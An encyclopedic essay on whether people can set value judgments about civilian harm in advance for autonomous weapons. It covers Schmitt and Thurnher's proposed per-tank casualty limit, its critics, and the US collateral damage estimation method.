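# Value judgments in autonomous weapons: whether people can set them in advance and whether machines should attempt them

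## What a value judgment in combat is and why autonomous weapons raise the question

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, chiefly to shoot down incoming missiles. Much of the argument about these weapons concerns engineering, such as whether sensors can tell a soldier from a farmer, but part of it concerns value judgments, which are decisions about what matters and how much. Facts alone cannot settle such decisions, and the law of war depends on them. For example, it forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is "excessive" relative to the military gain, and somebody has to decide what is excessive. Critics of autonomous weapons hold that a weapon acting on its own cannot legitimately decide this. Defenders answer that people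 decide it beforehand, when they program and launch the weapon, as they already do for other military decisions.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard view" and find close variants among governments, scholars and campaigners. The definition covers a weapon that a person supervises and can stop, as long as the weapon could pick and attack a target without that person.

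The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organization that promotes the law of war, describes how autonomous weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After activation, the weapon's sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. The weapon applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose the particular object or person the weapon hits, and cannot know exactly when or where it will strike. A weapon can work this way without artificial intelligence, as a landmine that explodes under a certain weight does.

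A remotely piloted drone usually does not count as an autonomous weapon, because its operator can still decide what to fire at and when, even from thousands of miles away. A "fire and forget" missile, which flies to its target without further help from the aircraft that launched it, does not count either. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), a legal defense of autonomous weapons by two professors at the US Naval War College, classes such missiles as semi-autonomous because the pilot identifies the target and the missile only locks on and attacks. The pilot does not have to see the target. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) gives the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that pilots generally launch at aircraft beyond visual range, using radar data.

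The boundary is harder to draw when a person picks out several targets at once. In September 2026 the chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons put on record an understanding that the people planning an attack have chosen the target if they have themselves identified a particular enemy formation. Under the same understanding, a system counts as autonomous if the planners have named only a category and the system works out which objects in that category to attack. The word "select" is still somewhat vague, and Horowitz points out that on a loose reading, homing weapons have been autonomous since the Second World War.

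Some definitions require far more of a weapon. The British Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no such weapons. Lundgren and Wood think the standard definition is too broad for most purposes, but they object more strongly to the demanding alternatives. They argue that a definition requiring a weapon to change its own internal states describes something no country could lawfully field, and so settles the debate in advance. The broad definition has a practical advantage for studying value judgments because it includes weapons that armed forces have used and whose users had to make decisions beforehand.

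So far those decisions have mostly been easy because they haven't involved weighing civilian lives. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places where there are no civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene (mines are an exception). But the ICRC sees these limits loosening, and Anews reported that after their November 2026 conference, governments had still not agreed whether new rules should be binding.

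### The rules an attacker has to apply

Three rules govern attacks that may hurt civilians, and all three appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Schmitt and Thurnher regard most of these rules as customary law, which also binds countries that have not joined.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at military targets. They may target combatants, and civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, they may target an object only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A school can become a lawful target when soldiers turn it into a headquarters, and can stop being one when they leave. If there is doubt,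 the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house, school or place of worship is not being used for military purposes.

The proportionality rule applies to attacks that pass this test. An attack on a military target can be lawful even if it kills civilians, but Article 51 prohibits an attack "which may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life", or injury to civilians or damage to their property, if the harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". "Incidental" here means that the attacker is aiming at something else. Article 57 repeats the rule as a duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must refrain from launching one that would violate it.

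Article 57 also contains the rule of precautions in attack. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit. If several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must pick the one whose attack endangers civilians least. An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is difficult to apply to autonomous weapons because it continues after launch, when the operator may no longer be watching.

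### One strike, taken apart

Suppose an army wants to bomb an enemy command post in a town, and its planners expect the bomb to kill five civilians as well. (Schmitt and Thurnher use much the same case.)

Some of what the commander needs to know is factual, even if it is hard to find out. This includes whether the building is still the enemy's command post, who is inside, who lives next door and how far the blast will carry. Better information would reduce the uncertainty about these facts. Armed forces have a procedure for part of this work, collateral damage estimation, which predicts civilian harm from factors such as the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are in them. Schmitt and Thurnher see no obstacle to programming a machine to do something similar, because the procedure uses objective data.

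Even if the estimate of five deaths is exactly right, the commander still has to judge whether destroying the command post would justify them. That judgment depends partly on another prediction, of how badly the loss would disrupt the enemy and for how long. But somebody then has to weigh that disruption against five lives, and the two have no common unit. Schmitt and Thurnher also observe that destroying the post early in a conflict brings a larger military advantage than destroying it when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. The same strike, with the same five deaths, might therefore be acceptable in the first case and excessive in the second.

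Uncertainty about the target also calls for a value judgment. If the intelligence makes it 90 percent likely that the building is the command post, that figure is an estimate of fact. Whether 90 percent is enough to attack depends on how bad it would be to bomb an apartment block by mistake, compared with leaving a real command post in operation. A doubt threshold is the level of certainty below which an attacker, or a weapon, must hold fire, and intelligence alone can't determine where to set it.

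The Protocol requires attackers to treat doubtful cases as civilian, but Schmitt and Thurnher argue that not all doubt bars an attack. On their reading, doubt bars an attack only when it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate, and a reasonable attacker tolerates more doubt in heavy fighting than in a quiet district. If they are right, applying a rule that looks like a test of fact requires a value judgment.

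Facts and values are not always this easy to separate. An estimate of five deaths can mean a near certainty of five, or an even chance of ten or none. The average is the same, and no estimation procedure can determine whether a commander ought to treat the two alike. Facts and values can be just as hard to separate when identifying a target. The ICRC notes that recognizing when an ordinary object has become a military target through its use depends on nuanced cues from the context, which a general target profile is poorly suited to capture. Still, the distinction is clear enough to show that better sensors would improve the estimate of five deaths but would not settle whether five is too many.

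### Why the law gives no number

The law of war sets no fixed number for how much civilian harm is too much, although one would make an autonomous weapon much easier to program. Schmitt and Thurnher report that the law has no accepted definition of "excessive", and they reject simply counting dead civilians against dead combatants. The only quantitative guidance they give is that the law tolerates more civilian harm when an attacker reasonably expects a greater advantage.

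As the command post example shows, military advantage varies with the state of the battle, so a fixed number of permitted deaths would be too lax on some days and too strict on others. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which Schmitt and Thurnher quote, therefore leaves commanders a "fairly broad margin" of judgment and relies on their common sense and good faith. Commanders have a lot of discretion under this approach, and they also want to win the battle. Their decisions are therefore held to a standard of reasonableness, based on what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time.

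The standard applies to what the commander expected before the attack, whatever happened afterwards. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen. That attacker has not broken the proportionality rule, provided that five deaths would not have been excessive. It should follow that an attacker who expected excessive harm did break the rule, even if the civilians happened to be away and none were hurt.

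A person who launches an autonomous weapon has to weigh every strike it might make, whereas a pilot about to drop a bomb weighs one target. Setting the weapon's limits before launch therefore differs from ordinary practice in more than timing, even though lawyers always judge an attack by what people reasonably expected beforehand. According to the ICRC, the user must be satisfied that any possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for the whole time that the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. That may be manageable for a weapon that guards a ship in the open sea for ten minutes, but it is much harder to see how anyone could do it for one that searches a town all afternoon.

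### Three questions in dispute

Human Rights Watch argued in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that machines cannot make such value judgments, because nobody could program a robot to duplicate the psychological processes that people use to assess proportionality. The ICRC objects on legal grounds that human beings must determine whether an attack is lawful and may not delegate that decision to a machine process. Schmitt and Thurnher conceded in 2013 that machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of military advantage on their own any time soon, but said a machine should have to meet the same standard of reasonableness as a soldier, not a standard of perfection.

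Schmitt and Thurnher say that people may make these judgments in advance and build them into a weapon. People can enter pre-set parameters (limits or values fixed before the weapon meets its target), decide where to launch it, or revise its instructions remotely, and they remain responsible for what follows. The ICRC thinks this can work only within strict bounds. It wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict. For other autonomous weapons, the treaty would restrict the area, duration and types of target, and allow their use only in situations without civilians.

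Some judgments in combat draw on emotion and experience, and people disagree about whether machines should imitate them. Horowitz reports opponents' argument that empathy can stop a soldier from killing an enemy who is still a lawful target but looks about to surrender, whereas a robot would follow its order. Keeping that restraint in an autonomous weapon would require reproducing it artificially. Schmitt and Thurnher give emotion less weight, since it has also led people to commit atrocities. Horowitz also describes the view of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who expects that machines could commit fewer war crimes than soldiers because they don't feel rage or fatigue.

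## A pre-set limit on civilian harm for attacking a tank

Schmitt and Thurnher proposed in 2013 that a person could weigh civilian lives against military gain beforehand and enter the result into an autonomous weapon as a number. Their example was an enemy tank, which is convenient because a tank's status as a target is fairly stable. The ICRC lists tanks among objects that are military "by nature". A civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers, by contrast, is a lawful target only while the army uses it. With a tank, most of the difficulty is deciding how many civilian deaths its destruction would justify.

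### How the limit would work

A person first decides on X, the most civilian harm that destroying a tank would generally justify, and enters it into the weapon. When the weapon finds a tank, its software estimates the civilian harm a strike would cause, much as armed forces already do in collateral damage estimation. If the estimate is higher than X, the weapon holds fire.

The person who chose X has already taken into account the military advantage of attacking the tank. The weapon therefore never assesses that advantage, and the proposal doesn't depend on machines learning to do so.

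They suggest only one value for X. They write that during intense fighting, valuing a tank at one civilian "would generally be reasonable". They don't derive this figure from anything, and they admit that choosing such a limit is very subjective. They think the limit only has to be reasonable, not exact.

Because military advantage changes with the battle, they say the limit must be either very conservative or adjustable. A fixed limit must be low enough to be acceptable whenever a commander would want to use the weapon. If destroying a tank would not justify even one civilian death at that point in the war, the commander does not launch the weapon.

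Operators could set an adjustable limit just before launch, or change it remotely while the weapon is searching. Schmitt and Thurnher also expect software will eventually adjust the limit itself, using variables people have specified, such as whether the tank is heading towards the front or away from it, and whether it is alone or in a group. A group of tanks is a greater threat, so destroying each one gives a greater military advantage.

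An operator who changes the limit remotely can consider anything he knows about the war. A programmer who writes a rule about a tank's heading has to decide in advance what the heading means, even though a tank driving away from the front may be retreating or moving round to attack from another side, and the sensor reading could be the same in both cases. That rule still delegates less to the machine than Ronald Arkin's proposal, under which software would compute the balance between civilian harm and military advantage.

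### An example with numbers

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that the limit is one expected death, where "expected" means the average of the possible death tolls, weighted by their probabilities. The weapon finds a lone tank beside a farmhouse. Its software calculates a 30 percent chance that four people are inside and would die, and a 70 percent chance that the house is empty. The expected number of deaths is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the weapon holds fire. If the chance that four people would die were 20 percent, the expected number would be 0.8 and the weapon would attack.

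If the tank belonged to a concentration and the software had therefore raised the limit to two, the weapon would attack at 30 percent as well, even though the people in the farmhouse would be in the same danger as before. The proportionality rule is supposed to permit more harm for a larger gain, but the outcome now depends on how much somebody decided a concentration should add to the limit.

Suppose instead that one strike is certain to kill one person, and another has a 1 percent chance of killing a hundred people who may be sheltering in a cellar and otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expected toll of 1.0, so the weapon treats them alike. But a commander who thinks a massacre is worse than a hundred separate deaths would refuse the strike near the cellar, and a commander who objects most to knowingly killing a person would refuse the other. Comparing averages gives no weight to either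 concern, so whoever chose that method has made a value judgment, perhaps without noticing.

A programmer could add another rule, such as requiring the weapon to hold fire if there is more than a 0.5 percent chance of killing twenty or more people. This would protect the people in the cellar. But someone would have to choose both figures, and, like X, they cannot be derived from measurements.

This does not refute the proposal, because Schmitt and Thurnher never claimed that the number would be free of values. It does weaken their separation of the estimate of harm, which rests on "objective data and scientific algorithms", from the limit, which contains the subjective judgments, because some of those judgments are in the estimate too. They write of a maximum level of collateral damage but do not specify whether it is an average or a worst case.

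A limit on deaths also leaves out injuries, damage to civilian property, and indirect effects. The ICRC counts indirect effects if they are reasonably foreseeable, however far away or late they occur. If a strike killed nobody but cut off a town's water, the count of immediate deaths would be zero. To include the lost water, someone would have to decide how much of it equals one death.

Military advantage, the other side of the balance, raises a similar problem. Jonathan Herbach, in *Into the Caves of Steel* (2012), suggested that the safety of the attacker's forces may count as part of the military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher disagree and treat it as a question about precautions. If Herbach is right, X could be higher for a tank that endangers the attacker's troops, so whoever sets the limit has to take a side.

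The limit also applies to each strike separately. A weapon with ten missiles could make ten strikes at 0.9 expected civilian deaths each, all below the limit, for a total of nine expected deaths. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether the ten tanks are worth more together than separately. According to the ICRC, an attacker may assess the advantage of several strikes in light of the whole attack only if the strikes belong together, as when the targets are radars in one air-defense system. Otherwise each strike has to be justified by its own advantage. Raising the limit for a concentration of tanks therefore seems easier to defend if the attack is meant to break up the formation than if the weapon happens to encounter several tanks.

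### A similar limit for doubt

Schmitt and Thurnher propose a similar mechanism for uncertainty about whether a target is lawful. Software would assign values to sensor readings and combine them into a likelihood that the target is lawful. That likelihood would fall sharply if a person appeared small enough to be a child, and rise if the person were carrying a weapon or launching a missile. People would set the doubt threshold at the point where a reasonable attacker with the same information would hold fire.

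Like the limit on civilian harm, this threshold could be fixed or adjustable. A weapon with a fixed threshold that allows a lot of doubt might be reasonable to use only on an active battlefield. Operators could tighten an adjustable threshold during the mission, for example if they learn from intelligence that there are displaced civilians in the area. Software might also allow more doubt about vehicles moving towards friendly forces.

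Doubt also affects the estimate of civilian harm, because the legal presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian covers people near the target too. Suppose four men are standing beside the tank, and each is equally likely to be a crew member or a farmer. The expected number of civilians is two, but if that much doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate, the presumption requires counting all four as civilians.

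An autonomous weapon does have one advantage here, because it need not protect itself. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that people could program it to hold fire until someone shoots at it, or to sacrifice itself to reveal where a combatant is. Soldiers can rarely take such risks to settle their doubts.

The ICRC rejects numerical values for judging people's status, and its examples count against the proposed doubt threshold. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them keeps his legal protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it while he is taking part in hostilities, even though both are carrying weapons. A soldier laying down his rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to fire. These people differ in their intentions, and adjusting the threshold would not make sensors better at detecting intention. Tanks pose less difficulty because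 they have a distinctive shape, so a doubt threshold seems much more credible for them than for people on foot.

### Where human judgment enters

Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the rules for attacks require many subjective decisions, and that autonomous weapons are unlikely to be capable of making them for the foreseeable future. They deny that this makes the weapons unlawful because, in their view, people still make those decisions, some of them in advance.

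People exercise their judgment when they program the weapon. They consider the relevant variables, choose a threshold and assign numbers to things the software can measure. For a weapon with fixed limits, they do this during development, possibly years before the war in which an army uses it.

If the limits are adjustable, people exercise judgment again when they change them, either before launch or while the weapon is on its way.

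The decisive judgment comes when a commander orders the weapon into battle. He needs to know its range, the blast radius of its munitions, and the values that other people have built into it. Ideally he can adjust those values. If he can't, he has to decide whether the weapon will behave lawfully in that place with the values it has, and the legal test is whether that decision is reasonable. A commander could therefore break the law with a weapon that worked perfectly, for example by sending one with a limit of one civilian death per tank against an army that was nearly beaten.

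Commanders can only do this if they understand the weapon. Schmitt's earlier article, *A Reply to the Critics* (2013), describes the American policy of the time, which required training so that commanders and operators understand how a system's autonomy functions and what its limitations are in realistic conditions. A commander can easily learn that a weapon's limit is one death, but would also need to know whether that is an average and which kinds of harm the software leaves out.

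On this account, the weapon applies what Schmitt and Thurnher call "shut-down criteria" and makes no legal judgment. The criteria determine when it breaks off an attack or requests guidance from an operator. Schmitt and Thurnher compare them to rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when its members may fire, and expect armed forces to make the criteria stricter than the law because no person is present at the attack.

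The comparison omits that a soldier whose rules of engagement allow him to fire can still decide not to, for a reason nobody wrote down. A weapon attacks when none of its criteria stops it, so in practice the limit permits attacks as well as preventing them. Schmitt and Thurnher would presumably answer that the commander gave the permission when he launched the weapon. That is a fair answer, but it depends almost entirely on how well he could foresee the attacks he was permitting.

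Commanders already permit attacks that they can't foresee in detail. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, describes soldiers as autonomous systems, because no training can cover every situation and commanders have to rely on their judgment. He argues that armed forces should field an autonomous weapon only if they can show that commanders can be as confident in its compliance with the law as in a soldier's. But commanders trust a soldier partly because he can deal with situations that nobody foresaw. A weapon that only applies a limit can't do that, so confidence in it has to come mainly from using it where surprises are rare. Corn thinks this is why an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles has caused much less alarm than landmines, although neither can tell civilians from combatants.

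### How the judgment goes out of date

Schmitt and Thurnher themselves identify the main weakness of judging in advance. When people control a weapon directly, they can sometimes reconsider up to the moment of impact. An autonomous weapon may keep receiving sensor data, but usually nobody can change its limits after launch or, if they are adjustable, after the last contact. The more time has passed since then, the more likely a result the commander didn't anticipate, and the less reasonable his decision to use the weapon becomes.

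Their example concerns "pattern of life analysis", which means studying the daily movements of people in an area. These movements can change. Suppose last week four people each spent one hour in ten at a roadside stall, so a strike on a passing tank would cause 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 expected deaths. Since then, four displaced people have moved in and are always there, so the true figure is now 4. If the weapon's sensors cannot detect people under the roof, its software still calculates 0.4 and the weapon attacks.

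Better sensors could correct that mistake, but they would not help if the limit were out of date. Suppose a commander launches the weapon during an armored assault, when one civilian death per tank seems reasonable to him, and the enemy's army collapses a few hours later. The weapon then finds a tank and correctly estimates that attacking it would cause 0.8 expected civilian deaths, which is below the limit. But destroying the tank no longer justifies a civilian death, and sensors pointed at the tank cannot detect that.

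An operator could fix this by lowering the limit remotely. But Schmitt and Thurnher caution that remote changes are less likely to be possible underwater or where the enemy is jamming communications, and that commanders in those conditions should treat the launch as their last chance to exercise judgment. They also give jamming as one reason armed forces will want autonomous weapons. Remote adjustment is therefore less reliable in one of the situations where autonomy would be especially useful.

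Some delay between judgment and impact is normal in war. One American cruise missile has a range of up to 2,000 miles and can spend a long time in the air. But the people who fire a cruise missile have usually picked its target and can consider what might change there during the flight. The user of a tank-hunting weapon has to consider this for every place where a tank might turn up.

### Human Rights Watch, Wagner and Herbach

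Human Rights Watch argues that a robot cannot duplicate human psychology. This is a strong argument against a weapon that itself weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and Schmitt and Thurnher largely accept it for the near future. It is weaker against a pre-set limit, because the weapon doesn't have to duplicate a judgment that a person has already made. But *Losing Humanity* also claims that the proportionality test "requires more than a balancing of quantitative data". If that is true, a number might not capture the person's judgment.

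Schmitt and Thurnher reply that a machine could not account for every scenario, but neither can a person who meets something unexpected in combat. They add that *Losing Humanity* itself acknowledges the broad margin of judgment that commanders enjoy. This seems to answer complaints about precision, since a commander may pick any one of several reasonable limits. It is less convincing against the complaint that the program may omit important considerations altogether. A surprised person can at least think about the new fact, whereas a limit changes only if someone listed that kind of fact beforehand.

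In *Autonomy in the Battlespace* (2012), legal scholar Markus Wagner argued from the same difficulty that distinction and proportionality allow autonomous weapons only "in the rarest of circumstances", which would make them useless. Part of his disagreement with Schmitt and Thurnher is over what counts as an autonomous weapon. Wagner separates autonomous weapons from automated ones, which people supply with the necessary data before use. An autonomous weapon, as he defines it, needs no human input during deployment or immediately before it, and its software decides which targets to attack and how and when. A tank-hunter whose commander sets its limit just before launch falls between these categories. Wagner could still be right that such a weapon would rarely be lawful to use, if the limit had to be close to zero in most places.

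Herbach thought that keeping people involved in each attack might be the only way to ensure compliance with the subjective rules. He also argued that armies should not field autonomous combat robots at all, because they cannot gauge the chances of avoiding civilian harm. Schmitt and Thurnher reject this second argument on both factual and legal grounds.

However, they interpret the duty to take precautions as making it unlawful to use an autonomous weapon if another readily available system could achieve the same objective with less harm to civilians. In the farmhouse example, a strike with 0.8 expected deaths is below the limit, but it would still be unlawful if a piloted aircraft could destroy the tank just as surely, at little risk to the pilot and without endangering the house. Staying below X is therefore not enough, because somebody also has to compare the alternatives.

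### The exchange on Völkerrechtsblog

In 2015 five lawyers debated these questions on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law. Sebastian Wuschka began with *Proportionality assessments under IHL* (international humanitarian law, or the law of war). He accepted that programmers could assign values to certain targets and set the number of civilian casualties that would not be excessive, but he objected that doing this in the abstract defeats the purpose of the assessment. A high-ranking leader may be a more valuable target than an ordinary soldier, and any target's value also depends on the state of the whole conflict.

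Wuschka also considered a proposal to let a weapon choose at random among the options that its rules of engagement allow, on the grounds that human commanders also differ from one another somewhat arbitrarily. He rejected this partly because of the right to life in human rights law, and partly because commanders use their margin of judgment to follow their conscience. He cited in support the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision that appeals to the laws of humanity and the public conscience in cases that written rules do not cover. He concluded that the law does not allow anyone to entrust proportionality assessments to autonomous systems.

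In her reply to Wuschka, *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015), Rebecca Crootof agreed that people cannot delegate the assessment to machines at present, but denied that this makes the weapons unlawful. She argued that Wuschka had treated the weapon as if it were the commander. The commander who authorizes the attack makes the assessment, and he need not anticipate every scenario of war. He must determine that anything the weapon might do, within a defined area and a limited time, would be proportionate given what he knows at launch. For this reason, Crootof advised against sending the weapons on long-range unsupervised missions or using them in unfamiliar environments.

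This answers much of Wuschka's objection, because a commander knows the state of the conflict when he launches the weapon and can choose a limit that reflects it. But he doesn't know what will change after launch or how the tanks that the weapon might meet will differ. If one of them carried the enemy's most senior general, a fixed limit could stop a strike that a person would consider justified. The limit could also allow too much civilian harm in a strike on a tank that hardly mattered.

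In a reply under the same title (2015), Rieke Arendt divided the assessment into two steps, first estimating the military advantage and the civilian harm, and then weighing one against the other. Arendt thought programmers could handle the estimates, for example by scoring military bases high for military advantage and schools high for civilian harm, but that no one had found a way to quantify the weighing. She concluded that autonomous weapons may lawfully make only those attacks that are unlikely to harm civilians at all, which in Schmitt and Thurnher's terms is a limit of roughly zero.

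Arendt's definition of autonomy makes this less of a contradiction than it appears. She calls a system automated if a given input always produces the same output, and autonomous only if it has some discretion. A weapon that always attacks a tank below a fixed limit would be automated in her sense, and its human commander would be responsible for precautions. She does not explain how the commander should choose the limit, and her doubts about quantifying the weighing would apply to him too.

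Boor and Nowrot (2015), in *Identifying even more Common Ground*, sided with Wuschka on value judgments but thought that he and Crootof agreed on more than they realized. Boor and Nowrot could accept some automatic functions, such as an immediate reaction to an incoming attack when the operator is far away, but insisted that a human must decide whether to launch an attack. Schmitt and Thurnher could say that their commander does this, but that is true only if launching the weapon counts as deciding on each strike that follows.

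### Whether a judgment about a type of situation is enough

The ICRC has since taken a position on that question that partly supports Schmitt and Thurnher. It holds that each time an autonomous weapon engages a target, that is a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. People must make the legal assessments, so they must make them before activation. The ICRC thus agrees that compliance must come from judgments made in advance, but it differs on how much those judgments must cover, since it requires every possible strike to be lawful.

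Schmitt and Thurnher describe a looser standard for choosing X, that it "generally comports" with the proportionality rule. Let A be the highest expected number of civilian deaths that destroying a particular tank would justify. A fixed limit rules out every excessive strike only if it is no higher than the lowest A among the tanks the weapon might meet. Suppose A is 3 for a tank firing on friendly troops, 1 for a tank driving towards the front, and 0.2 for a tank that has broken down far behind it. A limit of 1 might be reasonable in general, but it would allow an excessive strike on the broken-down tank. A limit of 0.2 would rule out excessive strikes on all three, but it would also prevent many lawful attacks on the tank firing on troops.

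A commander can therefore judge a type of situation in advance, rather than each attack, when the situations are sufficiently alike. If he sends the weapon against an advancing column in open country for twenty minutes, he can estimate fairly well the military value of destroying each tank. If he sends it over a contested town for two days, he must either set the limit so low that the weapon seldom attacks near civilians or accept that some attacks may cause excessive civilian harm. Adjustable limits help to the extent that the weapon can measure what makes one tank more important than another, or that someone can still contact the weapon to change the limit.

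The ICRC would avoid this problem through a treaty that keeps autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether and limits the number of strikes in one operation. If armies followed it, nobody would have to decide how many civilian deaths destroying a tank could justify, because autonomous weapons would not be used near civilians. But a force could not use such a weapon against a tank beside an occupied farmhouse, even where a pilot could lawfully attack it.

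Other recent writers disagree about how serious the remaining problem is. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, cites Schmitt's first reply to Human Rights Watch as an early argument similar to Wood's own, and criticizes "phantom concerns" that come from misunderstanding technology and military operations. Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, is more worried. He argues that proportionality requires complex, contextual judgment that weapons run by artificial intelligence would have trouble exercising, and that governments should adjust the law because they are unlikely to ban such weapons. Wood's criticism is fair when applied to the fear that a machine will invent its own values, which the tank proposal doesn't involve, but it doesn't address the worry that a limit goes out of date, which Schmitt and Thurnher raised themselves.

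The strongest recent objection comes from the ICRC, which argues that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues after launch. A technical feature such as automatic deactivation does not fulfill the duty by itself either. An army cannot excuse itself by saying that its weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene if it could feasibly have used a slower one that allowed intervention. A pre-set limit helps fulfill this duty by stopping strikes whose estimated harm is too high. But someone has to watch for anything the limit doesn't capture, such as the collapse of the enemy's army, and be able to call the weapon off. Schmitt and Thurnher's adjustable version could meet this objection in many cases, but only while a person remains in contact with the weapon.

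## Civilian casualty limits in American and Israeli air strikes

Armed forces have already set limits on civilian harm in advance for air strikes that people carry out. The United States did so from the early 2000s until 2018, and Israel reportedly did so in Gaza after October 2023. Both used a casualty threshold: if a strike was expected to cause more than a set number of civilian casualties, officers had to refer it to a higher authority or abandon it. These thresholds are a precedent for the similar limit that Schmitt and Thurnher proposed for a weapon that hunts tanks. But the American threshold mostly determined who would judge a strike, whereas their limit would determine whether the strike happened.

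### How American planners estimate the harm

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the procedure in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a manual that a classified version has since replaced. Planners have to answer five questions before an attack. Have they positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected buildings or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack cause? Finally, is that harm excessive relative to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

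The analysis has five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst looks up a radius that combines the reach of the weapon's effects with its likely aiming error, draws a circle of that radius around the target, and checks whether any civilians or civilian buildings lie inside. If none do, the estimate is "low" and the analysis normally stops. Otherwise, the analyst moves to the next level.

Level 1 uses a single radius large enough for almost any conventional American weapon, so the attacker can choose among them if the estimate is low. Level 2 considers only guided weapons. Level 3 uses the radius for a particular warhead and fuze. Level 4 generally requires the warhead to explode inside the target building or underground, where walls or soil absorb the fragments. Each step shrinks the danger area by restricting the attack, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that this can increase the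 risk to the mission and to American forces.

If civilians are still inside the radius after all this, the analyst has to estimate casualties at Level 5. Some targets, such as a building that serves both the enemy's army and civilians, go to Level 5 regardless.

The radii depend on people's decision about how much risk to civilians is tolerable, because weapons tests can only show how the risk falls with distance. At the first three levels, the radius ends where an unprotected person standing in the open would have less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. If thirty people stood just outside it, each with a 9 percent chance, an average of 2.7 would be seriously wounded, but the estimate would still be low and nobody would have to count them. The real risk is probably smaller because the tables round distances up.

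### Counting expected casualties

At Level 5 the analyst makes a separate calculation for each building or outdoor area that the weapon would affect:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The number of people comes from a table of typical densities for places such as schools, shops and apartment blocks, with separate figures for day, night and special events. The casualty factor is the fraction of those people the analyst expects to be hurt, either 1.0 or 0.25. For people inside a building, it is 0.25 if the building is entirely in the outer half of the radius, and 1.0 if any part of the building is in the inner half.

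Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a two-story apartment house near the target measures 50 by 40 feet, so it has 4,000 square feet of floor. Half of that is inside the radius, all in the outer half. If the table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate is 2 × 4 × 0.25 = 2 casualties. If it gives one person by day, the analyst rounds the result of 0.5 up to 1. With a threshold of one casualty, the estimate would still be low, but the planners would have to add the restriction "Day attack only".

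Besides determining whether a strike is acceptable, the method pushes planners to look for a less harmful way to carry it out. To match this, Schmitt and Thurnher's weapon would have to be able to take similar steps, such as waiting until morning.

The estimate uses the standard maximum density for each kind of place, which tends to make it too high, but the factor of 0.25 assumes that three out of four people in a damaged building will escape unhurt. The result is therefore neither an average nor a worst case. An autonomous weapon could easily do this arithmetic, but its designers would have to decide whether to keep those assumptions, and their choice would affect how many strikes fell below the limit.

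The count also includes injured people. The fourth question in an earlier Joint Staff briefing, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), is how many civilians will be "injured or killed". This takes injuries into account, but it gives a broken leg the same weight as a death.

When planners are unsure who is present, the rules favor civilians. Planners count everyone inside the relevant radius in a building with both military and civilian uses as a civilian casualty, unless intelligence shows otherwise. People who may be human shields count as protected if nobody knows whether they are there willingly. These rules are a kind of doubt threshold, and people set them long before any particular strike.

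### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), the first version of the manual, tells commanders that the procedure is not an exact science and that its results are not "ground truth". The 2015 version adds that nobody should present the Level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count".

The method has some important omissions. It does not count people whose presence planners cannot predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. It assumes the weapon will work as designed, and it does not apply to many guns and rockets that crews fire directly at a target. Estimates also go out of date, so an analyst who has no image of the area from the past 90 days must tell the commander about the added risk.

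The 2015 manual also excludes secondary explosions, for example from ammunition stored in the target, because planners cannot predict them consistently. Such explosions contributed to one of the worst American strikes of the war against Islamic State. On March 17, 2017, an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound-class bomb on a building in western Mosul to kill two snipers. Defense Daily, a trade publication, reported that the American military's investigation found that the bomb set off explosives Islamic State had planted there, and that more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days.

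The officer who approved the strike did not know that the civilians were inside. The investigating general concluded that the officer would have refused if he had known, because his assessment of proportionality would have been "drastically different". No casualty threshold could have prevented this, because the estimate did not include the people in the building. A threshold also can do little about mistaken identity, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff say causes most incidents of collateral damage.

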